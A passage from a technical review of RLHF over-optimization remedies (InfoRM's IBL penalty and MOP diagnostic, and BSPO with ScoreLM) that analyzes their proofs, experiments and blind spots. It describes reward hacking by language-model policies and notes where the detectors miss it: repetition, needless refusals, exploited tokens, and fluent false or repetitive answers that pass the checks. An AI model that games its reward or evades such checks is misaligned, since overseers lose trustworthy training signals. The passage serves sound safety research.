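where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and takes the place of the KL coefficient. Miao and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 0.1$. With 128 coordinates, each distance takes about 16,000 multiplications, a thousandth of what AdvPO needs for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

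If the latent vectors of SFT responses follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, their squared distances from the mean average 128, so a typical SFT response is about 11.3 units from the mean and receives a penalty of 1.13. Hardly any SFT responses are near the mean. The penalty therefore favours responses that are closer to the mean than the SFT policy's outputs usually are.

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) uses the same distance as a diagnostic. Under the normal assumption, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. This gives each response a p-value, the probability that an SFT response would lie at least as far out. MOP is the share of the current policy's responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, which in 128 dimensions corresponds to a squared distance of about 168, or a distance of 13.0. At that threshold,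 an unchanged policy would have a MOP of about 1 percent. Because MOP counts only large distances, it could fall below its starting value if the policy collapsed towards one bland kind of answer near the mean.

In practice, the calculation departs from this ideal. Miao and colleagues discard SFT responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid so that the rest look closer to a normal distribution. This shrinks the estimated covariance, so some genuine but unusual SFT responses can be counted as outliers. They also apply a further mapping to the latent vectors that makes hacked responses stand out more. MOP is more useful for following a trend within a training run than as a calibrated error rate.

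The 2024 version of the method used the same reference set in its Cluster Separation Index, which groups the trained policy's outputs into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT output, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. Using the nearest output instead of the overall mean can matter when the SFT policy has several distinct kinds of output. Suppose one coordinate is near −5 for poems and +5 for legal advice, with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind. A response at 0 resembles neither, but it lies at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance along that coordinate is zero. Its nearest SFT output is likely to be at least 2 units away. The newer Mahalanobis measure is easier to compute during training, but it summarises all the SFT outputs with a single mean and covariance.

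### Are bad responses outliers?

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and then trained them with reinforcement learning. They generated responses to prompts from fifteen datasets and asked GPT-4 to flag reward hacking, meaning behaviour that exploits errors in the reward model. GPT-4 was to flag a response if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. For every model and dataset, they report that the flagged responses were much further from the fine-tuned model's outputs than the unflagged responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning, which stayed close to those outputs.

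These labels have some human support. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), several of the same researchers had two experts check hacking labels, and the experts agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5 percent of dialogue responses. GPT-4 had trouble recognizing hacking in summaries from simple instructions, so the researchers used InfoRM's latent vectors to label those, and the experts agreed with 95 percent of the labels. The summary result is more relevant because it directly compares human judgement with labels derived from the latent space.

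The definition of hacking limits what the result can show. It covers repetition, needless refusal and irrelevance. A competent fine-tuned model seldom makes such obvious errors, so responses that contain them unsurprisingly differ from its usual output. A fluent, relevant answer that makes a false claim meets none of the three criteria. If the reward model overrates such answers, GPT-4 would label them normal, and their closeness to the SFT cluster would look like a success for the method.

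The result also depends on the distance formula. On Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses from the rest, while the groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance and nearly all cosine distances were close to zero. This ablation used only the SFT outputs as the reference set. A simple way to test the reference set would have been to also compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the labelled responses and compare the two Mahalanobis distances on the same hacked samples.

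In a more revealing comparison, Miao and colleagues replaced InfoRM with a standard reward model. Responses were more scattered in that model's latent space, and the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking, so they conclude that IBL and MOP should be used only with InfoRM. This suggests that distance from the SFT outputs is not informative in itself. InfoRM's latent space differs because the bottleneck has removed most features that did not help to predict labellers' choices. The labelled pairs therefore help determine which differences between responses count towards the IBL distance, even though they are not its reference set.

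The drawback of this contribution is that the bottleneck makes good and bad responses more likely to share a latent vector. If labellers rarely checked citations, and so preferred responses with invented citations as often as those with accurate ones, InfoRM's training objective does not favour keeping the distinction.

### What the penalty adds to performance

To separate the effect of IBL from that of the bottleneck, Miao and colleagues compared policies trained on InfoRM with and without the penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the policy with IBL won and lost; the rest were ties.

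| Policy | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 42.2 / 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 36.4 / 18.2 |

The policy with IBL did better in all sixteen comparisons, by 1 to 13 percentage points on the two datasets of general requests and by 15 to 26 on the two datasets of harmful requests. This fits the training curves, in which InfoRM alone still declined late in training on harmful requests but not on general ones. In another experiment with two helpful prompts for every harmful one, which lowers the risk of hacking, the lead was 2 points on Anthropic-Helpful and 9 on Anthropic-Harmless. IBL seems to help mostly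 where reward hacking still occurs with InfoRM alone. The bottleneck itself had a larger effect. On Anthropic-Harmless with Llama2-7B, InfoRM without IBL beat a standard reward model by 56 points.

Miao and colleagues also cite the low MOP of policies trained with IBL as evidence that the penalty prevents hacking. This evidence is weak because IBL directly penalizes the distance from which MOP is calculated, so MOP would fall even if the distance had nothing to do with quality. Their early-stopping experiment avoids this circularity. They trained a policy on a standard reward model without penalizing the distance, and used MOP only to decide when to stop. Judged by GPT-4, the resulting policy was much better than one trained to the end, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty.

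Early stopping requires a timely signal of hacking. The older Cluster Separation Index detects outliers, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as early indicators of hacking. However, Miao and colleagues' 2024 paper lists a delay in detection among the method's limitations.

### The proof that IBL is pessimistic

Like the proof behind AdvPO, this one assumes a linear reward, here $r = w^\top z$, and an ellipsoid of plausible weights. The labelled comparisons give the ellipsoid its shape:

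$$\Sigma_{\text{rm}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_{c,i}-z_{r,i})(z_{c,i}-z_{r,i})^\top$$

This is the matrix $H$ of the Bayesian linear head without its weighting factor and its small constant, so it counts only what the comparisons reveal. Multiplying out each term gives

$$z_c z_c^\top + z_r z_r^\top - z_c z_r^\top - z_r z_c^\top$$

Miao and colleagues then assume that every labelled response is an independent draw from the SFT policy and that the latent vectors have a mean of zero. The last two products average out to zero. Each of the first two averages out to $\Sigma$, the covariance of the SFT outputs, so $\Sigma_{\text{rm}} \approx 2N\Sigma$. If $b$ is again the size of the ellipsoid, the lowest plausible reward of a response is

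$$\hat w^\top z - b\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma_{\text{rm}}^{-1}z} \;\approx\; \hat w^\top z - \frac{b}{\sqrt{2N}}\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$$

which is the IBL objective with $\gamma = b/\sqrt{2N}$ and $\mu = 0$. The assumption that the SFT policy wrote the labelled responses is what allows the covariance of its outputs to stand in for that of the labelled data. Without it, $\Sigma$ contains no information about what labellers compared.

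Even when that assumption holds, IBL matches AdvPO's penalty only approximately. The formula implies that four times as many labels should halve $\gamma$ if $b$ stays the same, but in practice developers choose $\gamma$ by trial and error. InfoRM computes its reward with a small neural network, so the reward need not be linear in $z$. The proof of equivalence also treats the lowest average reward under a single set of weights as equal to the average of each response's own lowest reward. The latter is usually lower, so IBL is stricter than AdvPO's penalty on the average response.

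The proof's independence assumption is a more serious problem. InfoRM computes each latent vector from the prompt and response together, so the vectors for two responses to the same prompt are likely to be similar. If their correlation along some direction is $\rho$, the comparisons contribute $2N(1-\rho)$ times the variance in that direction instead of $2N$ times. At $\rho = 0.9$, they carry a tenth of the information that the proof assumes, and the uncertainty should be about 3.2 times larger. The SFT outputs may vary widely along that direction simply because the prompts do. IBL would then treat the direction as well understood even though the labels provide little information about it.

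### A reference set from one source and labels from another

Miao and colleagues did not use preference data made up of labelled SFT outputs, although they defend their main assumption by saying that preference datasets typically consist of them. They fine-tuned the four models on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and trained the reward models on the Anthropic-Helpful and Anthropic-Harmless pairs. Those pairs date from 2022, before any of the four models existed, so none of the SFT policies could have written them. The summarization experiment used the TL;DR dataset at every stage, which brings the preference data closer to the SFT policy's outputs, but the fine-tuned Llama2-7B had not written the labelled summaries either.

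With such a mismatch, IBL can penalize movement towards the labelled responses. Suppose that on one latent coordinate the SFT outputs are centred on 0 and the labelled responses on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. IBL penalizes a response at 3 more heavily than one at 0, even though 3 is in the middle of the labelled data and 0 is at its edge. A penalty based on distance from the labelled responses would be heavier at 0.

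It is unclear how far apart the labelled responses and the SFT outputs were in these experiments, but there is a hint that they differed. InfoRM's training pulls the latent vectors of labelled responses towards a standard normal distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. If the SFT outputs shared that distribution, Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance would give nearly the same results. The results were very different in the ablation, so the SFT outputs must vary much more in some directions than in others. Either the bottleneck was too weak to give the labelled responses an even spread, or the SFT outputs were distributed differently from the labelled responses.

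One 2024 experiment by Miao and colleagues meets the assumption about authorship, because a fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote both responses in each pair. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. With a standard reward model, the gold reward eventually fell. With InfoRM, it kept rising along with the proxy reward, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. But the experiment predates IBL, and the 2025 experiments had no gold reward, so IBL's success comes from a setting in which the proof doesn't apply.

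### Typicality

The most likely explanation for that success is that distance from SFT outputs measures how typical a response is of the fine-tuned model, and a competent model rarely fails severely. A model fine-tuned on ShareGPT rarely generates a response that repeats the same point five times, so such a response is suspicious regardless of which responses were in the labelled pairs. The distance is evidence about the response, and it bears on the reward's accuracy only indirectly, because a high reward for a response with an obvious fault is probably wrong.

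Typicality is a poor way to detect faults that the SFT policy already has. Suppose the SFT policy agrees with a user's mistaken claim 10 percent of the time, and the labelled pairs hardly ever test this. The reward for agreeing is then little better than a guess. If the guess is too high, training may raise the rate of agreement to 100 percent, but each agreeing response is as typical as before, so its penalty does not increase. Miao and colleagues call IBL a distribution-level penalty, but it averages the distances of individual responses and does not compare how often the two policies produce each kind of response.

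The reward model can also judge unusual responses accurately. A related problem affects methods that use distance to detect when inputs to image classifiers and similar models are unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these methods wrongly equate a large distance between features with being outside the training distribution, and that larger models and more data do not correct the mistake. IBL must also assume that responses unlike the SFT outputs have unreliable rewards. *IR³* (2026), which tries to identify the features that a policy exploits, similarly criticizes InfoRM and other existing remedies for acting on all behaviour at once without knowing which features cause the hacking.

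### Responses better than the SFT policy's

Reinforcement learning is meant to produce better responses than the SFT policy does, and a response better than any of that policy's outputs is by definition unusual for it. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis that traces over-optimization to errors among the highest-scoring responses, where a reward model has to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. The base model rarely produces such answers, so caution about them is reasonable, but a penalty for being unusual applies equally to excellent responses and to those that only appear excellent.

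A policy evidently doesn't have to leave the SFT cluster to improve. Miao and colleagues observed that normal responses stay near the cluster after training. In their 2024 experiments, a policy trained with InfoRM beat its SFT policy in 57 percent of comparisons on Anthropic-Helpful and lost in 16 percent, while producing few outliers.

The geometry of the latent space helps explain this. In an idealized case, the reward is linear and the SFT outputs are normally distributed in 128 dimensions. A response whose reward is three standard deviations above the SFT average, but is otherwise ordinary, has an expected squared distance of $127 + 9 = 136$. Its distance is about 11.7, compared with 11.3 for an ordinary response, so at $\gamma = 0.1$ its penalty is only about 0.04 points larger. The reward would have to be more than six standard deviations above average for the response to exceed the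 outlier threshold of 168.

The objection is stronger when a better response differs in many ways at once. A shift of one standard deviation in 50 of the 128 directions raises the expected squared distance to 178, beyond the threshold, although no single change is unusual. A policy that learned to work through problems step by step, or to ask for missing information before answering, might change in this way. The problem would not show up in policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters that mostly refined their existing style. A response that the reward model overrates by three standard deviations, but that is otherwise ordinary, also loses only the same 0.04 points as a good one.

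## Staying within the support of the behavior policy

A Mahalanobis penalty applies to every unusual response, even one that the reward model can score accurately. The alternative is to let the policy maximize reward freely within a boundary and apply a heavy penalty only outside it. BSPO draws this boundary around the support of the behavior policy β. Both the idea and the term "behavior policy" come from offline reinforcement learning.

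### Matching the data or staying inside its support

An offline agent usually learns a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves this estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. If $Q$ overestimates the value of an action that isn't in the fixed dataset, nothing in the data corrects the error, and training passes it back to earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a simulated running robot on recordings of an expert. The estimated values became very large while the robot's actual returns were negative, and adding more recordings did not help.

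One remedy is to make the agent choose each action about as often as the data source did. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary, and that it is enough to forbid actions whose probability under the data source falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$ and let the agent redistribute probability among the rest. Suppose the data source took the right action in some state 10 percent of the time. An agent limited to a KL divergence of 0.5 from the source can take that action only about half the time, because always taking it requires a divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. A support constraint with a threshold of 1 percent lets the agent take it every time. If the source had been right 95 percent of the time, always taking the right action would require a divergence of only 0.05, and the two constraints would hardly differ. The advantage of a support constraint therefore depends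 on good actions being present in the data but uncommon.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments fit this reasoning. Their method, BEAR, clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a million steps recorded from a half-trained policy. When they replaced its constraint with a KL constraint, the method did well on data from a near-optimal policy but worse than BEAR on the mediocre data from the half-trained policy, even after careful tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning often did well on data from a random policy, where every action is inside the support. However, BEAR enforces support only approximately, by comparing a few actions sampled from the policy with a few from the data, so support is only one possible explanation of why the looser constraint did better on the mediocre data.

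A more direct approach is to estimate the behavior policy's probabilities, $\beta(a \mid s)$, and use them in the penalty. In SPOT, introduced in Wu, Wu and colleagues' *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent maximizes $Q(s,a) + \lambda \log \beta(a \mid s)$, averaged over states. This still favors common actions within the support, since the penalty is $0.69\lambda$ for an action with probability 0.5 and $4.6\lambda$ for one with probability 0.01. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes that preference by penalizing only actions whose probability is below a threshold.

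These methods change the policy's objective, while others change the value function. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still divides the field this way. *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lowers the values of all out-of-distribution actions and updates the rest in the ordinary way. BSPO does nearly the same, treating tokens as actions.

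The analogy between offline reinforcement learning and RLHF is incomplete because the outcome of an unrecorded action is unknown in the first setting but known in the second. In RLHF, adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward model scores every finished response. The uncertainty is whether that score is right. Kumar and colleagues' account of errors spreading through the value function therefore doesn't justify BSPO. It has to be justified by the claim that the reward model is accurate inside the support of β and inaccurate outside it.

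### One network for the reward and the behavior policy

Dai and colleagues estimate β with the reward model itself. Developers normally remove the part of a language model that predicts the next token (the language-model head) and put a score head in its place. ScoreLM keeps both heads on one shared network and trains them together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \beta(a_t \mid x, a_{0:t-1})\big]$$

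The first term is the usual preference loss. The second trains the network to predict each token $a_t$ of the labelled responses from the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value in the experiments, the second term is small. If the negative log-probability of a labelled token averages 2, the second term adds 0.02 to the loss, while the preference term adds 0.69 for a pair whose two responses have equal scores.

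Dai and colleagues found that ScoreLM predicted held-out preferences about as well as a standard reward model at all three sizes they tested. It adds very little computation, because a single pass through the network gives both the score and the probability of every token under β. The smallest ScoreLM in the experiments was based on GPT-2, which splits text into tokens differently from the Llama-based policy, so a token-by-token test needs some way to align the two tokenizations.

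### The value of an unsupported token

BSPO treats the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state $s$, and the next token as the action $a$. The behavior-supported Bellman operator is a rule for updating the value of each token:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{\beta} Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0 \\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

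Here $s'$ is the text with the new token added and $\gamma$ is now a discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The first line is the ordinary update. The second gives an unsupported token the lowest value any token could have, $Q_{\min} = r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest possible reward.

A separate network called the critic estimates the value $V$ of each unfinished text. The critic learns from the ordinary target if the text's last token is supported, and otherwise from a constant, which Dai and colleagues set to −15. They also tried −10, −20 and −25 in a setting where the lowest reward was −10, and the training curves were similar.

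Suppose someone asks when a shop opens and the policy has written "At nine" so far. With probability 0.9 it adds a full stop and ends, which earns a reward of 3. With probability 0.1 it adds "!!!" and ends, which the reward model overrates at 4. The token "!!!" has a probability of 0.00002 under β, so it counts as unsupported. All other tokens are supported, and rewards are not discounted. The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

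| Critic | Value after "At nine" | Advantage of the full stop | Advantage of "!!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| BSPO, "!!!" at 10% | 1.2 | +1.8 | −16.2 |
| BSPO, "!!!" at 1% | 2.82 | +0.18 | −17.82 |

Training makes "!!!" more common with the ordinary critic but rarer with BSPO, which gives the text ending in "!!!" a value of −15 regardless of the finished response's score. The penalty also lowers the value after "nine" from 3.1 to 1.2, even though "nine" is supported, because there is a one-in-ten chance that something unsupported follows. If the policy could have written "9" instead and finished with a reward of 2.5, training would favor "9" for a while, even though "At nine" with a full stop is better. This side effect disappears as "!!!" becomes rarer and the value after "nine" approaches 3.

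The table uses one-step advantages, as in the theory. The published pseudocode uses generalized advantage estimation, the usual method in PPO, which adds the value changes at later tokens, weighted by powers of a parameter $\lambda$. After "!!!", the value rises from −15 to the actual reward of 4, a gain of 19. The advantage of "!!!" becomes $-16.2 + 19\lambda$, which is negative only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.85. At the common setting of 0.95 it is +1.85, so the later gain cancels the penalty and training would reinforce "!!!" as strongly as the full stop. Dai and colleagues' table of settings doesn't list $\lambda$. Unsupported tokens stayed rare in their runs, so the method evidently worked there despite any cancellation, but anyone who reimplements BSPO from the pseudocode should check for it.

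### What the theorems establish

The first theorem shows that the operator is a contraction. If two critics assign different values to supported tokens, one update shrinks the largest difference to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. For unsupported tokens, both critics assign $Q_{\min}$ after one update. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a difference of 10 shrinks to at most 3.7 after 100 updates. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting values, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1.

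By the second theorem, those values are exactly $Q_{\min}$ for an unsupported token and between $Q_{\min}$ and the ordinary value for a supported one. Until the policy stops producing unsupported tokens, supported tokens can lose value too, as "nine" does in the example. Dai and colleagues often describe BSPO as penalizing unsupported tokens without affecting supported ones, which is true only after that point.

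According to the third theorem, a policy that repeatedly switches to the highest-valued token improves at each round until it is the best of all policies that use only supported tokens. The proof assumes exact values and an exact choice of the best token, while real training uses an approximate critic and small steps. The proof also assumes that the policy reaches every possible text with positive probability. A policy that always chooses the best token cannot meet this condition because it writes only one response to each prompt, so the theorem holds only if the improvement also applies to texts that the policy never visits.

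The larger limitation is that "best" in the theorem means best under the proxy reward, which is what training maximizes. The proof doesn't involve the gold reward, so if the reward model overrates a supported response, the theorem implies that BSPO will find it.

### The threshold

A language model never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so BSPO counts a token as supported if its probability under β exceeds 0.0001. For comparison, a uniform distribution over the 32,000 tokens of the Llama vocabulary would give each one about 0.00003.

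Dai and colleagues tested thresholds from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$. The three middle values, $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, prevented over-optimization, while the two extremes gave slower improvement. They suggest that the highest threshold excludes acceptable tokens and that the lowest allows some out-of-distribution tokens. Since the range that worked spans two orders of magnitude, the threshold doesn't have to be chosen very precisely, but they found this range by tracking the gold reward, which developers don't have in real training.

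The value lost by setting the threshold too high can build up over a response. Wu and colleagues show that if excluding actions loses at most $\alpha_\varepsilon$ of value at any one step, the total loss is at most $\alpha_\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times the per-step bound when $\gamma = 0.99$.

### The experiments

For their main experiments, Dai and colleagues built a gold model with 8 billion parameters from Llama 3 and trained it on 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses from many language models. They used the gold model to relabel 30,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. This design lets β differ substantially from the policy's starting distribution, unlike the experiments in which the SFT policy writes all the labelled responses.

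The five baselines were PPO with and without a KL penalty, two reward model ensembles, and constrained PPO. One ensemble averaged the scores of four reward models and subtracted a multiple of their variance, and the other took the lowest of the four scores. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near the level at which earlier runs began to over-optimize.

With all three proxies, both the proxy and gold rewards rose throughout BSPO's training, and BSPO reached the highest gold reward. Most of the baselines over-optimized. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the baselines as over-optimization set in and stayed low in BSPO. BSPO's low count shows only that its penalty worked as intended. The rise in the baselines is more informative because nothing in their training refers to β.

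The methods ranked in the same order in two variations of the experiment. In one, the researchers corrupted 15 percent of the proxy's training labels, which lowered the gold reward of every method. In the other, they trained the proxy on 20,000 pairs from AlpacaFarm, and its lower accuracy made PPO and the lowest-score ensemble over-optimize earlier. BSPO also produced responses of moderate length without explicit length control, while PPO's approached the maximum length.

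These results all rely on a gold model. For a test closer to ordinary use, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o instead of human judges to compare checkpoints. The Elo rating in the last column combines all the pairwise comparisons. Alpaca-7B itself has a rating of 1178.

| Method and training step | Win rate against Alpaca-7B (%) | Elo rating |
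|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 79 | 50.8 | 1182 |
| PPO, step 158 | 46.8 | 1164 |
| Lowest-score ensemble, step 79 | 53.2 | 1202 |
| Lowest-score ensemble, step 158 | 51.8 | 1195 |
| BSPO, step 79 | 57.5 | 1225 |
| BSPO, step 158 | 61.5 | 1254 |

BSPO was the only method that improved between the two checkpoints. PPO declined by only four percentage points, which Dai and colleagues call severe, and it had hardly improved on Alpaca-7B before that. The test left out a stronger baseline, PPO with a well-chosen KL penalty. With only two checkpoints, we also can't tell whether BSPO would have declined later.

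### From support to accuracy

In a separate analysis, Dai and colleagues found the most direct evidence that the reward model is more accurate inside the support. They collected the responses that a policy generated during ordinary PPO training and paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. They then measured how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response. The two models agreed 75.91 percent of the time for pairs of supported responses, about as often as on the proxy's test set, but only 58.10 percent of the time for unsupported responses.

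These figures, in the paper's main text, come from the run with the widest gap of the three. In the other two runs, accuracy was 71.56 percent with support and 62.25 percent without it, and 74.81 percent with support and 59.01 percent without it. Across the three runs, accuracy averaged 74 percent with support and 60 percent without it. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the proxy was still somewhat informative about unsupported responses.

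The gap is consistent across runs, but support may not be its only cause. As training proceeds, unsupported responses become more common, but the proxy's accuracy can also fall for other reasons. Late in training, the proxy scores almost every trained response above the initial one, because the policy has learned to produce responses that the proxy scores highly. The proxy's accuracy is then close to the share of trained responses that the gold model also scores above the initial one. If the gold reward falls for any reason, including noise in the scores of familiar responses, measured accuracy falls too.

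A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the proxy is right 76 percent of the time early in training and 55 percent late in training, regardless of support, and that 80 percent of the early responses are supported but only 30 percent of the late ones. With equal numbers of early and late responses, accuracy is 70 percent for supported responses and 60 percent for unsupported ones. Support has no effect in this example, yet the gap is about as large as in the narrowest of the three runs. Averages over whole runs cannot rule out this explanation. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same training step, with similar proxy rewards, would be much more informative.

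Length is another possible cause, because a single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported, so longer responses are more likely to be unsupported. If each token independently has a 0.1 percent chance of falling below the threshold, about 10 percent of 100-token responses and 39 percent of 500-token responses are unsupported. PPO's responses grew very long during training. If the proxy overrates long responses, as reward models often do, it would be less accurate on unsupported responses even if the rare tokens did not reduce its accuracy.

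BSPO's training results avoid part of this problem because they come from an intervention. Penalizing unsupported tokens kept the gold reward rising. Any penalty that slows optimization might have some of this effect, although BSPO also did well compared with KL penalties of several strengths. A more specific control would penalize the same number of tokens chosen another way, such as those that are rare under the SFT policy. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from avoiding rare tokens in general and would depend little on the labelled data.

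The absence of unsupported tokens is weak evidence that the reward model's score is accurate, even if their presence is a reliable warning. BSPO checks tokens one at a time, but the reward model scores the whole response. Once a response has repeated a sentence twice, a language model usually gives a high probability to each token of a third repetition. A response that repeats itself for a page can therefore consist almost entirely of well-supported tokens, even if no labelled response looks like it. Contradictions between distant paragraphs can also pass BSPO's check.

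Kumar and colleagues' theory makes the same point formally. They bound how far a supported policy can stray from the data in terms of coverage:

$$C(\Pi_\varepsilon) \;\le\; C(\beta)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\varepsilon)}\right)$$

The left side measures how much more often policies that use only supported actions can visit a state than the data source did, and $C(\beta)$ is the same quantity for the source itself. The term $f(\varepsilon)$ is the source's lowest probability of visiting any state that supported actions can reach. A robot keeps returning to similar states, so this probability may be reasonably high. In text, every different beginning of a response is a new state. After 50 tokens that each have a probability of 0.1 under β, the probability of visiting the resulting state is $10^{-50}$, and the bound is too large to be useful. A limit on the total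 log-probability of a response would exclude such unlikely sequences, but it would also bring back SPOT's preference for common choices.

Errors in the other direction are less serious but easy to find. A correct answer may contain an uncommon surname whose first token falls below the threshold, and BSPO then gives it a value of −15, the same as gibberish. In offline reinforcement learning, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) addresses this by raising the values of out-of-distribution actions that it classes as beneficial and lowering those of the harmful ones. An RLHF version would need evidence of benefit other than the reward model's score, since the reliability of that score is in doubt.

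The boundary is also less closely tied to the labels than its definition suggests. Thirty thousand pairs contain almost none of the unfinished texts that a policy will produce in training, so β's probabilities for a new text are mostly generalizations from the labelled responses and from pretraining, which taught the network to continue nearly any kind of text. A language model can therefore predict plausible continuations for a much wider range of texts than the reward model can judge reliably.

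The difference is greatest for unfamiliar prompts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may be unable to judge any response to such a prompt reliably. Proofs in offline reinforcement learning exclude this case. For instance, the proof in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) covers only states in the dataset, each of which has at least one recorded action. ScoreLM returns a complete set of probabilities for any prompt, and some tokens will almost always exceed 0.0001, whereas a simple table of frequencies for β would make the gap obvious because it would have no entry for a new prompt. If the labelled pairs contain no legal questions, β will still support fluent legal prose, and BSPO will let the policy maximize a reward that isn't based on any legal comparisons. ScoreLM's language-model loss covers only the tokens of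 responses, so its probabilities don't directly indicate that a prompt is unfamiliar.

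## Where the three reference sets disagree

Changing the reference set can reverse a conclusion about reliability even when the formula stays the same. Suppose responses have only two features, detail and informality, each averaging zero in both sets. The labelled responses have a variance of 4 in detail and 1 in informality, while the SFT outputs have a variance of 1 in detail and 4 in informality. Response A, at (4, 0), is unusually detailed, and response B, at (0, 4), is unusually informal. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of each squared coordinate divided by its variance.

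| Response | Squared distance from the labelled responses | Squared distance from the SFT outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 16/4 + 0/1 = 4 | 16/1 + 0/4 = 16 |
| B, at (0, 4) | 0/4 + 16/1 = 16 | 0/1 + 16/4 = 4 |

A is therefore 2 units from the labelled responses and 4 from the SFT outputs, and B is the other way round. If both sets are normally distributed, 1 percent of each set's members have a squared distance above 9.21, the chi-squared cutoff for two dimensions. At that cutoff, the distance from the labelled responses flags only B, and the distance from the SFT outputs flags only A. The disagreement also affects ordinary responses, since about 13 percent of the SFT policy's outputs would exceed the cutoff for the labelled set before any reinforcement learning.

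If the reward is linear and each label gives information about a single response, distance from the labelled responses correctly ranks A and B by how uncertain their scores are. With $n$ labelled responses, the error in the weight for detail is proportional to $1/\sqrt{4n}$ and the error in the weight for tone to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The uncertainty in A's score is 4 times the first error and the uncertainty in B's is 4 times the second, so B's score is twice as uncertain as A's.

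But labellers compare responses in pairs, which can reverse the order. Suppose the two responses in a pair have correlation $\rho$ in detail and are uncorrelated in tone. Then $N$ pairs provide information proportional to $8N(1-\rho)$ about detail and $2N$ about tone. Once $\rho$ exceeds 0.75, A's score is the more uncertain one, and the distance from the SFT outputs would rank the two correctly by coincidence.

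Suppose A also contains a product code, and one of the code's tokens has a probability of 0.00005 under β. The embedding of the whole response may hardly change, so A is still about 2 units from the labelled responses and passes the distance test. The support test rejects A because the token's probability is below BSPO's threshold of 0.0001. An average would hide this token. If the other 299 tokens each have a probability of 0.3, the rare one lowers the average log-probability only from −1.20 to −1.23. Every token in B may be well supported, in which case the two tests disagree on both A and B, even though they are built from the same labelled responses. For A, the support test has raised a false alarm if the product code is correct, but the distance test has missed a real fault if the code is gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

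### Which warning is right

The table applies the same reasoning to five situations that developers might face. The entries follow from how each measure works and are not experimental results.

| Case | Distance from labelled responses | Distance from SFT outputs | Support of β | Right warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models than the policy wrote the pairs | High at first, lower as the policy comes to resemble them | Low at first, higher as the policy improves | Flags some of the policy's own wording | Labelled responses |
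| The pairs come from an old dataset | High for newer styles of response | Low | Flags some newer wording and formatting | Labelled responses, but mainly as a reason to collect new labels |
| The response resembles rejected answers | Low | High if the SFT policy rarely writes this way | Flags little | None needed if the reward is already low; otherwise SFT outputs |
| The response is better than any SFT output | Low only if labellers saw similar responses | High if it differs in many ways | Flags little | Labelled responses, if the pairs compare excellent answers |
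| No labelled pair resembles the prompt | High if the embedding reflects the new subject | Low | Flags little | Labelled responses |

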